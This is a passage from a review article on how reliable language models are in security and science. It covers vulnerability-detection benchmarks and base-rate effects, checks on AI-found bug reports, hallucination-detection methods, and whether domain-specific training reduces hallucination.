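| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 90% | 33 | 45.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found six more vulnerable functions than Defense-LLM but wrongly flagged 24 more sound ones. Codex 5.3 and GPT-5.4 did worse than Defense-LLM on both measures. C code was the most difficult, and four of the six general-purpose models had a recall of at least 95% on it but a precision of at most 58%.

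Defense-LLM's lead over Codex could easily be chance, because seven false alarms out of only 72 sound functions are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 19%. Its lead over the other five models is too large to dismiss as chance, but some of it may reflect Defense-LLM's instruction to be cautious rather than a better understanding of code. Dahiya and colleagues could have tested this by asking the general-purpose models for a confidence level and raising the threshold until each flagged as few sound functions as Defense-LLM did.

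The listed F1 score for Claude Opus 4.7 is 0.774, although its precision of 0.732 and recall of 0.910 give 0.811. The listed F1 scores match the average of two F1 scores, one for finding vulnerable functions and one for finding sound ones. This average lowers the scores of models that raise many false alarms, so the listed scores are not comparable with ordinary F1 scores from other papers.

### When vulnerable functions are rare

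Defense-LLM's false positive rate of 9.7% is tolerable on this benchmark. It flagged 73 functions, and 66 of them were vulnerable, a precision of 90%. But just over half of the benchmark's functions are vulnerable, and the share in real software is far lower, so the same error rates would give lower precision there.

Suppose a company scans 10,000 functions, of which 100 are vulnerable. With a recall of 0.85, the model finds 85 of them. It also flags 9.7% of the other 9,900, which is about 960 false reports. Precision is 85/(85 + 960), or about 8%, so its engineers would read roughly eleven false reports for every real one.

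In general, if *v* is the share of functions that are vulnerable, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate, then

*precision* = *rv*/(*rv* + *f*(1 − *v*)).

The table keeps *r* at 0.85 and *f* at 9.7%, and changes only how common vulnerable functions are.

| Vulnerable share | True reports per 10,000 functions | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52%, as in the benchmark | 4,420 | 466 | 90% |
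| 10% | 850 | 873 | 49% |
| 1% | 85 | 960 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 8.5 | 969 | 0.9% |

The problem is hard to see on a balanced benchmark because it contains so few sound functions for a model to flag wrongly. The benchmark is also too small to show that a model has solved the problem. When 1% of functions are vulnerable, a model with a recall of 0.85 needs a false positive rate below 0.9% for at least half of its reports to be correct. A model that flagged none of the 72 sound functions could still have an actual false positive rate of about 4%. Showing that the rate is below 0.9% would require about 350 sound functions with no false alarms.

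The 1% is an assumption, and real false positive rates may also differ from those on benchmarks. For sound code, Hu and colleagues used only repaired versions of vulnerable functions, which probably look more suspicious than ordinary functions. A benchmark with the same mix of code as a real project would be more useful than a balanced one.

Rule-based scanners have the same problem, and some researchers use language models to filter their warnings, but the filter can discard real flaws. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tested this on Android drivers, which connect the operating system to hardware. Letting a model make the final decision often removed more false alarms, but every model tested also dismissed confirmed bugs. The study's system, EVIDENT, uses the model only to reconstruct the code surrounding a warning and leaves the decision to a conventional analyser.

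### Confirming a flaw by running the program

A stronger check requires the model to demonstrate the flaw by writing a proof of concept, which is an input that should trigger it. Separate software then runs the program with that input. If the reported flaw is a use-after-free, a memory-checking tool can stop the program when it accesses memory it has already freed. A report about a function that does not exist would fail this test.

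Suppose such a test confirms 80% of the real flaws and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. Of the 85 true reports in the example, 68 would remain, along with about 10 of the 960 false ones. Precision would rise from 8% to about 87%, but the company would lose 17 real findings. It could keep the unconfirmed reports in a separate list for engineers to read when they have time.

These rates are invented, and a real test can be wrong in either direction. *Antiproof* (2026), a system that builds such demonstrations, can make mistakes when a program needs special hardware or an outside login service that the test environment has to imitate, so its developers review the test environments by hand. The model's proof of concept can also be faulty. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that open-source maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-written reproducers (steps or code meant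 to trigger a bug), compared with 5.1% of other reproducers. The person submitting a report should therefore run the test rather than rely on the model's account of the result.

### How many reports proved real in 2026

Current models find many real vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the known flaws in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. The same model found a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that would have let an attacker forge a bank website's certificate.

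Anthropic (2026) also publishes running totals for the flaws its models find in open-source software. By November 2, the models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, reproducing each issue as part of the review, and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. The rate was far lower, at 8%, in the example where a model gave one quick verdict on each function and nobody checked it.

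The 94.2% reflects the verdicts of firms that Anthropic hired, not acceptance by maintainers. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that confirmed findings include duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix. The firms gave priority to findings that seemed serious, so the rate may differ for unreviewed candidates. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, including 3,225 sent directly without the firms' review, and had patched 629 of the flaws, or about 12%. This is a lower limit on the share that were real, since a volunteer may take months to fix a genuine flaw.

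Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, questioned an earlier version of the confirmation rate because the public record showed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when someone edits its details and creates a new entry. The severity ratings are more telling, because they show that a report can exaggerate the danger of a real flaw. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

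In an experiment, Liu and colleagues used AI to find bugs, followed their own rules for reproducing and checking each one, and submitted 53 reports. Maintainers accepted 37 (70% of those submitted and 95% of those decided), rejected two and had not yet decided on the other 14. The 70% compares with an acceptance rate of 25.5% across all 120,918 bug reports that the researchers collected from 101 projects.

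The experiment had no control group, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the checking. The researchers also chose which bugs to report, and both figures cover bugs of every kind, many unrelated to security. The larger dataset gives some evidence that checking helps, since reports in which AI had helped to reproduce the bug had 2.25 times the odds of being valid, while AI help with writing the report made no clear difference. At curl, where maintainers judge whether each report describes a real vulnerability, the confirmed share had recovered from below 5% to only about 16% by April 2026.

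Checking a suspected vulnerability now takes more effort than finding one. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that an unchecked report from a stranger is now worth little more than a model's raw output, because maintainers can run the same models themselves.

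## Detecting hallucination without an answer key

Running a program can confirm a reported software flaw, but most language model output has no such test, and in daily use nobody has the correct answer to compare it with. A detector has to rely on other signals, such as the probability the model assigned to its own words, whether it gives the same answer twice, or whether a retrieved document supports the answer. The detector turns the signal into a risk score, and the user chooses a threshold above which to check or discard an answer.

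### How researchers score a detector

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

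AUROC does not show how many false alarms a user will see. An evaluator can show this by reporting precision at a fixed recall. As with vulnerability scans, precision falls when errors are rare. At 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate, precision is 63% when 30% of answers are hallucinated, but only 11% when 3% are.

A detector can also have high precision simply because the model hallucinates often. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tested detectors on models that answer questions about medical images. On MedGemma-4B, a specialised model, the detector RadFlag had a precision of 73%, averaged over all levels of recall. But the model hallucinated in 76.5% of its answers, so flagging answers at random would have done slightly better. RadFlag's AUROC was 0.37, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

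### Token probabilities

The detector that needs the least computation takes one answer and the probability that the model assigned to each token when generating it. It averages the logarithms of these probabilities and flags answers with a low average.

Averaging token probabilities can hide a low probability on the token that matters most. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, 19 with a probability of 0.99 and one, the end of a CVE identifier, with 0.30. The geometric mean is 0.93 per token, which looks safe. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.25, but this method makes long answers look doubtful just because they are long. A hundred tokens at 0.99 each multiply to 0.37.

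Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model that consistently gives Paris as the capital of France may still split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

Detectors based on token probabilities work best when an answer depends on an exact name, date or amount. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on four general-purpose models, the newest of them GPT-5.4. On one financial question, the correct answer was December 15, 2022, and the model got only the year wrong. The researchers' TopK score measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the leading candidates for each token, averages this over ten answers, and adds the variation in confidence between the answers. On finance and law questions from AA-Omniscience, TopK had an AUROC of 0.72 for GPT-5.4.

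Many commercial services reveal little or nothing about these probabilities. Pawar and colleagues requested five candidates per token, but GPT-5.4 returned only one, so its score depended entirely on the variation between answers.

### Disagreement and semantic entropy

Anyone with access to a chatbot can check for hallucination by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. If one run lists vulnerabilities A, B and C and another lists A, B and D, the runs share two of the four distinct items, an agreement of 0.5. The method assumes that made-up items vary more between runs than correct ones do.

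For answers in prose, the difficulty is deciding which ones agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and put two in the same group if each implied the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers in group *k*, then

*semantic entropy* = −Σ *p<sub>k</sub>* ln *p<sub>k</sub>*.

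This version is for models whose token probabilities are unavailable. When they are available, each answer can be weighted by its probability.

Suppose an analyst asks a model ten times which vulnerability an attacker used, and it names one CVE identifier six times and another four times. The entropy of the answers is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It would be ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten identifiers were different, and 0 if they were all the same, even if that identifier was wrong.

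Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning. The models in those experiments, such as Llama 2, are now old.

The grouping can separate answers that mean the same thing or combine answers that differ. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the program separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and treated a correct answer as doubtful. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. When GPT-5.4 read amounts from handwritten cheques, semantic entropy scored exactly 0.50, because a wrong digit hardly changes the embedding. Two CVE identifiers that differ by one digit could be grouped together for the same reason.

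Long answers need an extra step, since two good paragraphs about a drug may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of fresh answers to those questions. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) instead generates 25 new responses and records whether each one supports, contradicts or does not address the claim. The score is the entropy over those three outcomes, so if all 25 responses contradict the claim, the entropy is 0 and the detector treats the claim as safe.

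### When the model repeats its mistake

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect only errors that change from one attempt to the next, which they call confabulations. A model that has learned a false fact will repeat it, so sampling more answers will not expose the error. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for nearly the opposite, an error that recurs however the user phrases the question.

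Repeated errors now seem to be a large part of the problem. In Pawar and colleagues' tests, all the sampled answers fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations, depending on the dataset. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.62 across seven datasets. These datasets are small, with 30 to 200 questions each, but the scores are too consistently below the original 0.79 to dismiss.

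Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated the two kinds of error, counting an error as repeated if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's original answer. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, on science questions.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
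| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy works best when a model's errors vary across samples and worst when they repeat. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. Sampling methods may therefore detect fewer errors as models improve.

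A second model helps because different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. But some errors are common to many models. All five of Churilov's models invented some of the same package names, and comparing the models would only have made those names look more credible.

Another way to detect hallucinations is to rephrase the question. Kim and colleagues distinguish errors that disappear when the user rewords the question from those that persist. Rewording can expose the first kind even if the model gave the same answer to the original prompt ten times.

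### Probes of a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers run the model on questions with known answers, mark each reply right or wrong, and train the probe to tell the two apart. Once trained, the probe doesn't require the model to answer the same question several times, but it needs access to the model's internals, which most commercial services do not give.

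Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested probes on seven general-purpose models with up to 7 billion parameters. In every model above 410 million parameters, the confidence of the output detected hallucinations better than the probe did. But the probe could flag a question before the model had written anything, which would let a system search for documents first.

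Specialists mainly need to know whether a probe trained on general knowledge works in their own field. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained probes in six fields on five small general-purpose models. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the size of its effect on the layer's output, then fitted a classifier that discards all but the most useful of several hundred thousand neurons. The average AUROC fell from 0.78 when probes were tested in the field they were trained on to 0.56 when they were tested in a different one. A probe trained on general questions scored 0.60 on science and 0.51 on finding vulnerabilities in code. Even a probe trained on vulnerabilities scored only 0.59 at finding them.

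Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different fields involve different hallucination neurons, but their six datasets also involve very different tasks. The financial task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence, the moral one is to make an ethical judgment, and the code one is to decide whether a function is vulnerable. They counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, so the probes may have failed to transfer between fields because the task changed, rather than the knowledge required.

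Other results support this reading. Tan and colleagues transferred probes between trivia and science questions, both of which have short factual answers. For errors that vary, a Llama probe trained on trivia scored 0.91 on science, against 0.92 for one trained on science. *HACK* (2025) changed only the prompts within one trivia dataset and found a performance loss of less than 5%. A chemist could probably use a probe trained on other short factual questions to check short factual answers about chemistry, but should not expect it to work on reaction planning.

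Probes may also work less well on specialised models. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a neuron-based detector had an AUROC of about 0.77 to 0.81 on three medical models (BioMistral, Meditron and PMC-LLaMA) and 0.84 to 0.86 on the general-purpose Llama 3.1. These are different models with different errors, so the gap does not show that medical training caused the lower scores.

Detecting errors with probes has not led to a way of removing them. Vaddi and Vaddi switched off the neurons their probes had selected, and the hallucination rate changed by 0.2 percentage points. Roy and colleagues tried to correct errors by shifting activations in the direction their probes had found, but this failed in all seven models.

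### Comparing an answer with documents

A grounding checker estimates the probability that a document implies a claim. The risk score for an answer is usually one minus the average of these probabilities across the answer's claims. Unlike the methods above, a grounding checker can catch an error that the model repeats every time. But it needs a relevant document, and if that document contains the same error, the checker will score the claim as supported.

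Measuring how similar an answer is to its source is not enough to detect hallucinations. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this similarity had an AUROC of about 0.38 on the HaluEval dataset, because false answers use the same vocabulary as faithful ones. A checker trained on HaluEval scored about 0.96.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six methods, including grounding checkers, across four general-purpose models and three sets of questions, giving 72 configurations. The table gives each method's average AUROC.

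| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entailment checker | 0.88 |
| Retrieval followed by an entailment check | 0.66 |
| The model's rating of its own claims | 0.57 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.56 |
| Another language model as judge | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.45 |

The 72 configurations rest on only 24 questions, eight from each set. If half of the eight answers are wrong, there are 16 pairs of right and wrong answers to rank, so a perfect score is not very impressive. Cherif also sampled only two answers per question for semantic entropy, so it can only be 0 or 0.69. Its low score is little evidence of how the method performs with ten samples. Cherif recommends at least five.

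The entailment checker's lead is large enough to be interesting, but it doesn't show how well the checker works on specialist science. The "scientific" questions come from TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. Those questions normally come without a source passage, so the checker's perfect score on them depends heavily on what evidence it received.

Such checkers also need little computation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that a small entailment model scored claims as well as much larger language models did. They report that it used less than a hundredth of the computation, although their figures imply about a thirtieth when compared with gpt-oss-20b for a single check.

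### MedHallu and "not sure"

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *MedHallu*, a test of 10,000 items from PubMedQA, a collection of biomedical research questions. For each question, a general-purpose model wrote a hallucinated answer of about the same length as the correct one. The researchers normally kept an answer only if it fooled at least one of three other models, and rated it hard if it fooled all three. The models being tested then had to classify answers as hallucinated or not.

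GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, had an F1 of 0.74 overall and 0.63 on the hard items. Its F1 rose to 0.88 when it was given the relevant research text. The other general-purpose models averaged 0.53 without the text and 0.78 with it. Four specialised medical models averaged 0.52 without it and 0.66 with it, so they were evidently worse at using the evidence.

The models scored very poorly without the text. The weakest had a precision close to 0.5, which suggests that about half of the answers they were shown were hallucinated. If so, a program that flagged every answer would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, and only GPT-4o had a higher F1.

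Pandit and colleagues also let the models answer "not sure". The table shows five of the 13 models, without the research text.

| Model | Type | F1 when forced to decide | F1 with "not sure" | Items decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General-purpose | 0.74 | 0.80 | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | General-purpose | 0.62 | 0.76 | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini | General-purpose | 0.61 | 0.67 | 98% |
| UltraMedical | Specialised | 0.62 | 0.59 | 70% |
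| OpenBioLLM | Specialised | 0.48 | 0.49 | 99.7% |

GPT-4o improved by six points but left 66 of every 100 answers for a person to check. That may be acceptable in a hospital pharmacy, but it is a different service from one that checks everything. UltraMedical skipped 30% of the items and still did worse, so it was not selectively skipping the items it was likely to get wrong.

Many of MedHallu's hallucinated answers are accurate but incomplete or do not address the question. About 76% of all the hallucinated answers are classed as misinterpretation of the question. The example for this category describes vitamin C accurately but does not say whether it helps patients with sepsis. The example for another category, incomplete information, is "Penicillin kills bacteria". Only 0.5% of the items involve fabricated methods or evidence, which researchers might fear most.

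The false answers may also be recognisable by their style. *PARALLAX* (2026) found that a simple baseline using only text embeddings beat its own activation-based detector on both MedHallu and HaluEval. A detector can therefore score well on these datasets by learning how a model writes when told to hallucinate. Unintended hallucinations may not have the same style.

### Why a threshold may fail in another field

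Even a detector that ranks answers well needs a new threshold when the questions change. Suppose a company flags every answer with a semantic entropy above 0.5. A model asked repeatedly how many people sit on a criminal jury may correctly say 6, 7, 12 or 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction, but the high entropy triggers a false alarm. If the model has learned a CVE identifier wrongly, it may give the same wrong identifier ten times, and the detector will miss the error because the entropy is low.

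Cherif chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on one set of questions and then used it on another. A threshold set on everyday factual questions had an F1 of 0.71 on those questions, 0.56 on TruthfulQA and 0.42 on commonsense questions. Each set had only eight questions, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

The ranking of methods changes too. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the AUROC of semantic entropy for Qwen3 8B fell from 0.82 on trivia to 0.64 on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many academic subjects. On questions about medical images, semantic entropy averaged 0.57 in *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (2026), where the best method reached 0.68.

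Pawar and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the method and threshold together, using labelled examples from the intended task. They also measured how many hallucinations each method caught with false alarms limited to between 1% and 15% of sound answers. Raising the limit from 5% to 15% caught many more hallucinations on some datasets but hardly any more on summaries of financial texts, where the models stated wrong figures consistently and with high confidence.

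Few studies have tested hallucination detectors directly on security text. *Hallucinations at the Firewall* (Woo, 2026) proposes testing entropy, agreement between answers and conformal methods on vulnerability assessment and malware analysis, but reports no results. Until such tests exist, security teams have little basis for trusting a general-purpose detector's default threshold.

### Dropping claims until the error rate is met

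Conformal methods use labelled examples to set the threshold so that the output meets a stated error rate. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) traces their use for filtering claims to Mohri and Hashimoto in 2024. They take a calibration set of *n* answers, split into claims that someone has marked true or false, and a confidence score for each claim, which can come from any of the detectors above.

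For each calibration answer, the program finds the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim, which is the score of the most convincing false one. It then sorts these *n* thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉,

where *α* is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 answers and *α* = 0.10, that is the 90th. If its value is 0.82, the program deletes every claim in a new answer that scores 0.82 or less.

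If the new answer comes from the same source as the other 99, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when all the thresholds are ranked. The chance that it is no higher than the 90th is therefore at least 90%, and in that case the filter removes every false claim. This guarantee holds even with a poor detector, but the program will then delete many true claims as well.

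An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often left answers empty or with too little information to be useful. They propose reporting the share of answers that keep at least one claim, and the share that still contain enough information to answer the question.

The guarantee also fails when the new answers differ from the calibration set. Chen, Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from other models. The share of fully correct answers fell below the target, most clearly in mathematics. It also fell below the target when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty.

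A 90% guarantee is an average over all questions. If a tenth of a pharmacist's questions concern rare drugs, the filter could succeed on only 45% of those questions and 95% of the rest, and still meet the target. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) offers a separate guarantee for each group of questions, which requires enough labelled answers in every group.

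Scientific reasoning is a further difficulty because deleting a false step can leave later steps without support. Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, require each claim to be true and to follow from the claims before it. When their system detects a violation, such as a statement that the force holding a block on a slope does work, it goes back and generates another continuation. With *α* = 0.10, they report scientific validity of 91.7%, but accuracy on a set of physics problems was 50.1%, barely above the 49.8% for DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose reasoning model. A chain of sound steps can still end in the wrong answer or fail to address the question.

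Conformal filtering is probably most useful where a team asks many similar questions and experts can label a few hundred answers. The team would have to repeat the labelling whenever it changed its model or began asking different questions.

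## Whether specialised training reduces hallucination

Specialised training might prevent some hallucinations, because a model trained on a field should need to guess less often. Alshahrani and Behzad (2026), in *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, warn that buyers of medical models already rely on this assumption, which nobody has properly tested.

The evidence so far does not support the claim that specialised training reduces hallucination in general. Training on a narrow task with checkable answers often reduces errors on that task. Training on a field's literature seems to improve overall accuracy only slightly, and sometimes lowers it.

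### The case for specialisation

Training a model on more of a field's texts should leave fewer gaps in its knowledge. Weerawardhena and colleagues tested this with CTIBench-RCM, in which a model must identify the type of weakness behind a vulnerability from its description. Their Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct got 69.2% right, compared with 55.8% for Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct and 62.3% for the much larger 70B version. Each wrong answer is a false statement about a vulnerability, so the specialised model made about 30% fewer false statements than the general-purpose model of the same size.

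Training can also teach a model to use a field's terms correctly. *BEACON* (2025) describes a system that labels cybercrime cases. About 36% of the baseline model's labels were absent from the answer key, and fine-tuning reduced this to 14%. Some of the gain may come from the model learning the habits of the people who wrote the key, since any label they left out counts as a hallucination. In chemistry, training on worked examples reduced fabricated claims in Chem-R's reasoning.

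Developers can also make a model more cautious. Defense-LLM, which labels a function sound when uncertain, wrongly flagged fewer sound functions than any of the six general-purpose models Dahiya and colleagues tested. But they did not test the model they built it from, so their results don't show how much the security training contributed.

### The case against

Training on new text changes the same parameters that hold a model's existing knowledge, so it can overwrite some of that knowledge. Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct scored 60.2% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 67.9% for Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. It also scored slightly lower on four of the six security tests, including SecBench (68.5% against 72.3%). Some of these gaps are small enough to be chance, but the overall pattern suggests that security training did not improve security knowledge in every area.

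Fine-tuning may also be a poor way to teach a model new facts. Abu Ahmad and colleagues cite two studies from 2024. Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning does little to help a model acquire new knowledge. Ghosal and colleagues found that fine-tuning on new knowledge increases hallucination, especially when the new facts fit badly with what the model learned in pretraining. One plausible explanation is that this trains the model to give specific answers without any basis. Suppose a training example asks for the CVE identifier of an obscure flaw and supplies the right number, but the base model has never seen that number. The example then trains the model to write a precise identifier it has no basis for, and it may do the same for the next obscure flaw.

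The third concern is that a model may copy the confident style of the scientific papers it is trained on. Scientists can write confidently about a result because they have done the experiment. A model that writes the same way without their knowledge would give readers less warning that an answer is doubtful.

### SciFactCheck

CiteVal is part of SciFactCheck, the benchmark Abu Ahmad and colleagues used to compare scientific models with their base models. Its 2,500 prompts are split equally among five fields: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioural sciences, and arts and humanities. Each prompt names one concept, such as silver nanoparticles or hate speech. The researchers took the concepts for the first four fields from survey papers with more than 100 citations, and those for arts and humanities from articles in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

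Each model had to write about 200 words on a concept from memory, without naming any studies, and then list references that supported its paragraph. The 18 models were seven scientific models, nine open general-purpose models, GPT-4o mini, and Sonar, a Perplexity model that searches the web.

The researchers checked the paragraphs with a version of FActScore that compared each claim with the survey or encyclopedia article behind the prompt. They also ran VeriScore on eight of the models and scored the references with CiteVal. Another program rated how certain the wording sounded, from 1 to 6. They measured internal confidence by the average log-probability per token.

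The table gives the median score per answer. The last column gives the effect size, roughly the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the usual spread of scores.

| Measure | General-purpose | Scientific | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims (FActScore) | 0.667 | 0.632 | 0.15 |
| Supported claims (VeriScore) | 0.647 | 0.600 | 0.13 |
| References (CiteVal) | 0.182 | 0 | 0.22 |
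| Certainty of wording | 4.837 | 4.869 | 0.15 |
| Internal confidence | −0.125 | −0.154 | 0.36 |

The scientific models did worse on claims and references. Their answers were worded with slightly more certainty, although their internal confidence was lower. Their median for references was 0, so at least half of their answers contained no reference that CiteVal could find.

All five differences are statistically significant, but with 2,500 prompts per model even a trivial difference would be. An effect size of 0.15 is small: if the scores followed a bell curve, a random answer from a general-purpose model would score higher than a random answer from a scientific one about 54% of the time. The difference in wording scores is 0.03 points on a six-point scale, too small for a reader to notice.

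### Seven pairs of models

Comparing each scientific model with its own base model is more informative than comparing the two groups. The table shows the general-purpose score first and the scientific score second. The reference scores are means, because several medians are 0. Internal confidence appears here as the equivalent probability per token.

| Pair | Supported claims (FActScore) | References (CiteVal) | Internal confidence | Certainty of wording |
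|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, S1-Base-8B | 0.706, 0.630 | 0.274, 0.164 | 91%, 87% | 4.892, 4.940 |
| Qwen3-32B, S1-Base-32B | 0.680, 0.625 | 0.373, 0.231 | 86%, 90% | 4.877, 4.898 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SciLitLLM1.5-7B | 0.684, 0.600 | 0.250, 0.212 | 89%, 85% | 4.845, 4.806 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SciLitLLM1.5-14B | 0.690, 0.615 | 0.323, 0.278 | 89%, 91% | 4.860, 4.845 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenScholar-8B | 0.683, 0.650 | 0.400, 0.327 | 70%, 69% | 4.821, 4.820 |
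| Tulu 2 7B, SciTulu-7B | 0.647, 0.651 | 0.059, 0.013 | 85%, 80% | 4.812, 4.854 |
| Tulu 2 70B, SciTulu-70B | 0.682, 0.684 | 0.300, 0.177 | 82%, 85% | 4.826, 4.839 |

S1-Base-8B fits the paper's conclusions best. It had fewer supported claims than Qwen3-8B, worse references, lower internal confidence and more assertive wording. SciTulu-7B was the only other model with both lower internal confidence and more assertive wording than its base model. The three larger scientific models had higher internal confidence than their base models, and both SciLitLLM models used less assertive wording. The claim that scientific training makes wording more assertive while lowering internal confidence therefore holds for two of the seven model pairs.

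The share of supported claims fell in five pairs and barely changed in the two SciTulu pairs. Part of the fall for SciLitLLM may come from FActScore's penalty for short answers, since SciLitLLM1.5-7B averaged 14.4 claims per answer, compared with 17.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. The penalty cannot explain the fall for the S1-Base models, which made more claims than the Qwen3 models.

Results on VeriScore are more mixed. The researchers had the resources to run it on only three of the pairs. SciLitLLM1.5-7B did worse than its base model, OpenScholar did better, and SciTulu-70B had the same median as Tulu 2 70B. Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest that OpenScholar did better because it retrieves papers. But the prompts supplied no documents, and OpenScholar had a lower reference score than plain Llama, which should not have happened if it had fetched real papers.

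Reference scores fell in all seven pairs, the most consistent result. But CiteVal also penalises short lists, so the lower scores do not show that scientific models invent a larger share of their references. SciTulu-70B listed an average of 2.1 references, compared with 5.1 for Tulu 2 70B. List length is less likely to explain the result for S1-Base-8B, which listed an average of 5.9 references, more than the expected five.

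Model size affected reference scores at least as much as scientific training did. SciTulu's mean score rose from 0.013 at 7 billion parameters to 0.177 at 70 billion, and Tulu 2's rose from 0.059 to 0.300. Size made almost no difference to the share of claims that the survey papers supported.

### Whether the scores measure truth

Abu Ahmad and colleagues asked people to check 958 claims about 50 of the concepts. Each field had two annotators with at least a bachelor's degree in it. When both annotators thought a claim was worth checking, they agreed on whether the evidence supported it 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30. Agreement was highest in the life sciences (kappa 0.57) and close to chance in the humanities (kappa 0.06).

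The automatic scores agreed with people even less. Kappa was 0.27 for VeriScore and 0.05, barely better than chance, for the FActScore version. The VeriScore figure may be too high, because the annotators worked largely from the search results that VeriScore had retrieved.

Many of the disputed claims were vague. One was that silver nanoparticles provide "superior" antibacterial coatings for medical implants, with no comparison given. One annotator might accept that as a fair summary while another might reject it as impossible to check.

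Such weak agreement makes the five falls in supported claims hard to interpret. Random errors by the judge would tend to shrink a real difference between models, so the true gap could be larger than reported. But if the judge favoured a particular writing style, the gap could mostly reflect style rather than accuracy. The annotators saw claims only from GPT-4o mini and Sonar, so the study cannot show whether the judge scored scientific models fairly.

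*SciTrust 2.0* (2025) also compared scientific and general-purpose models, and found the lowest hallucination rates overall in OpenAI's general-purpose o4-mini. The results for FORGE, a scientific model, depended on the detector. It hallucinated least among the scientific models when measured by a method that compares repeated answers, but had particularly high rates when measured by Lynx, a model trained to detect hallucination. FORGE may repeat the same mistakes, which comparing its answers would miss, or the two detectors may have different faults.

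### Medical models

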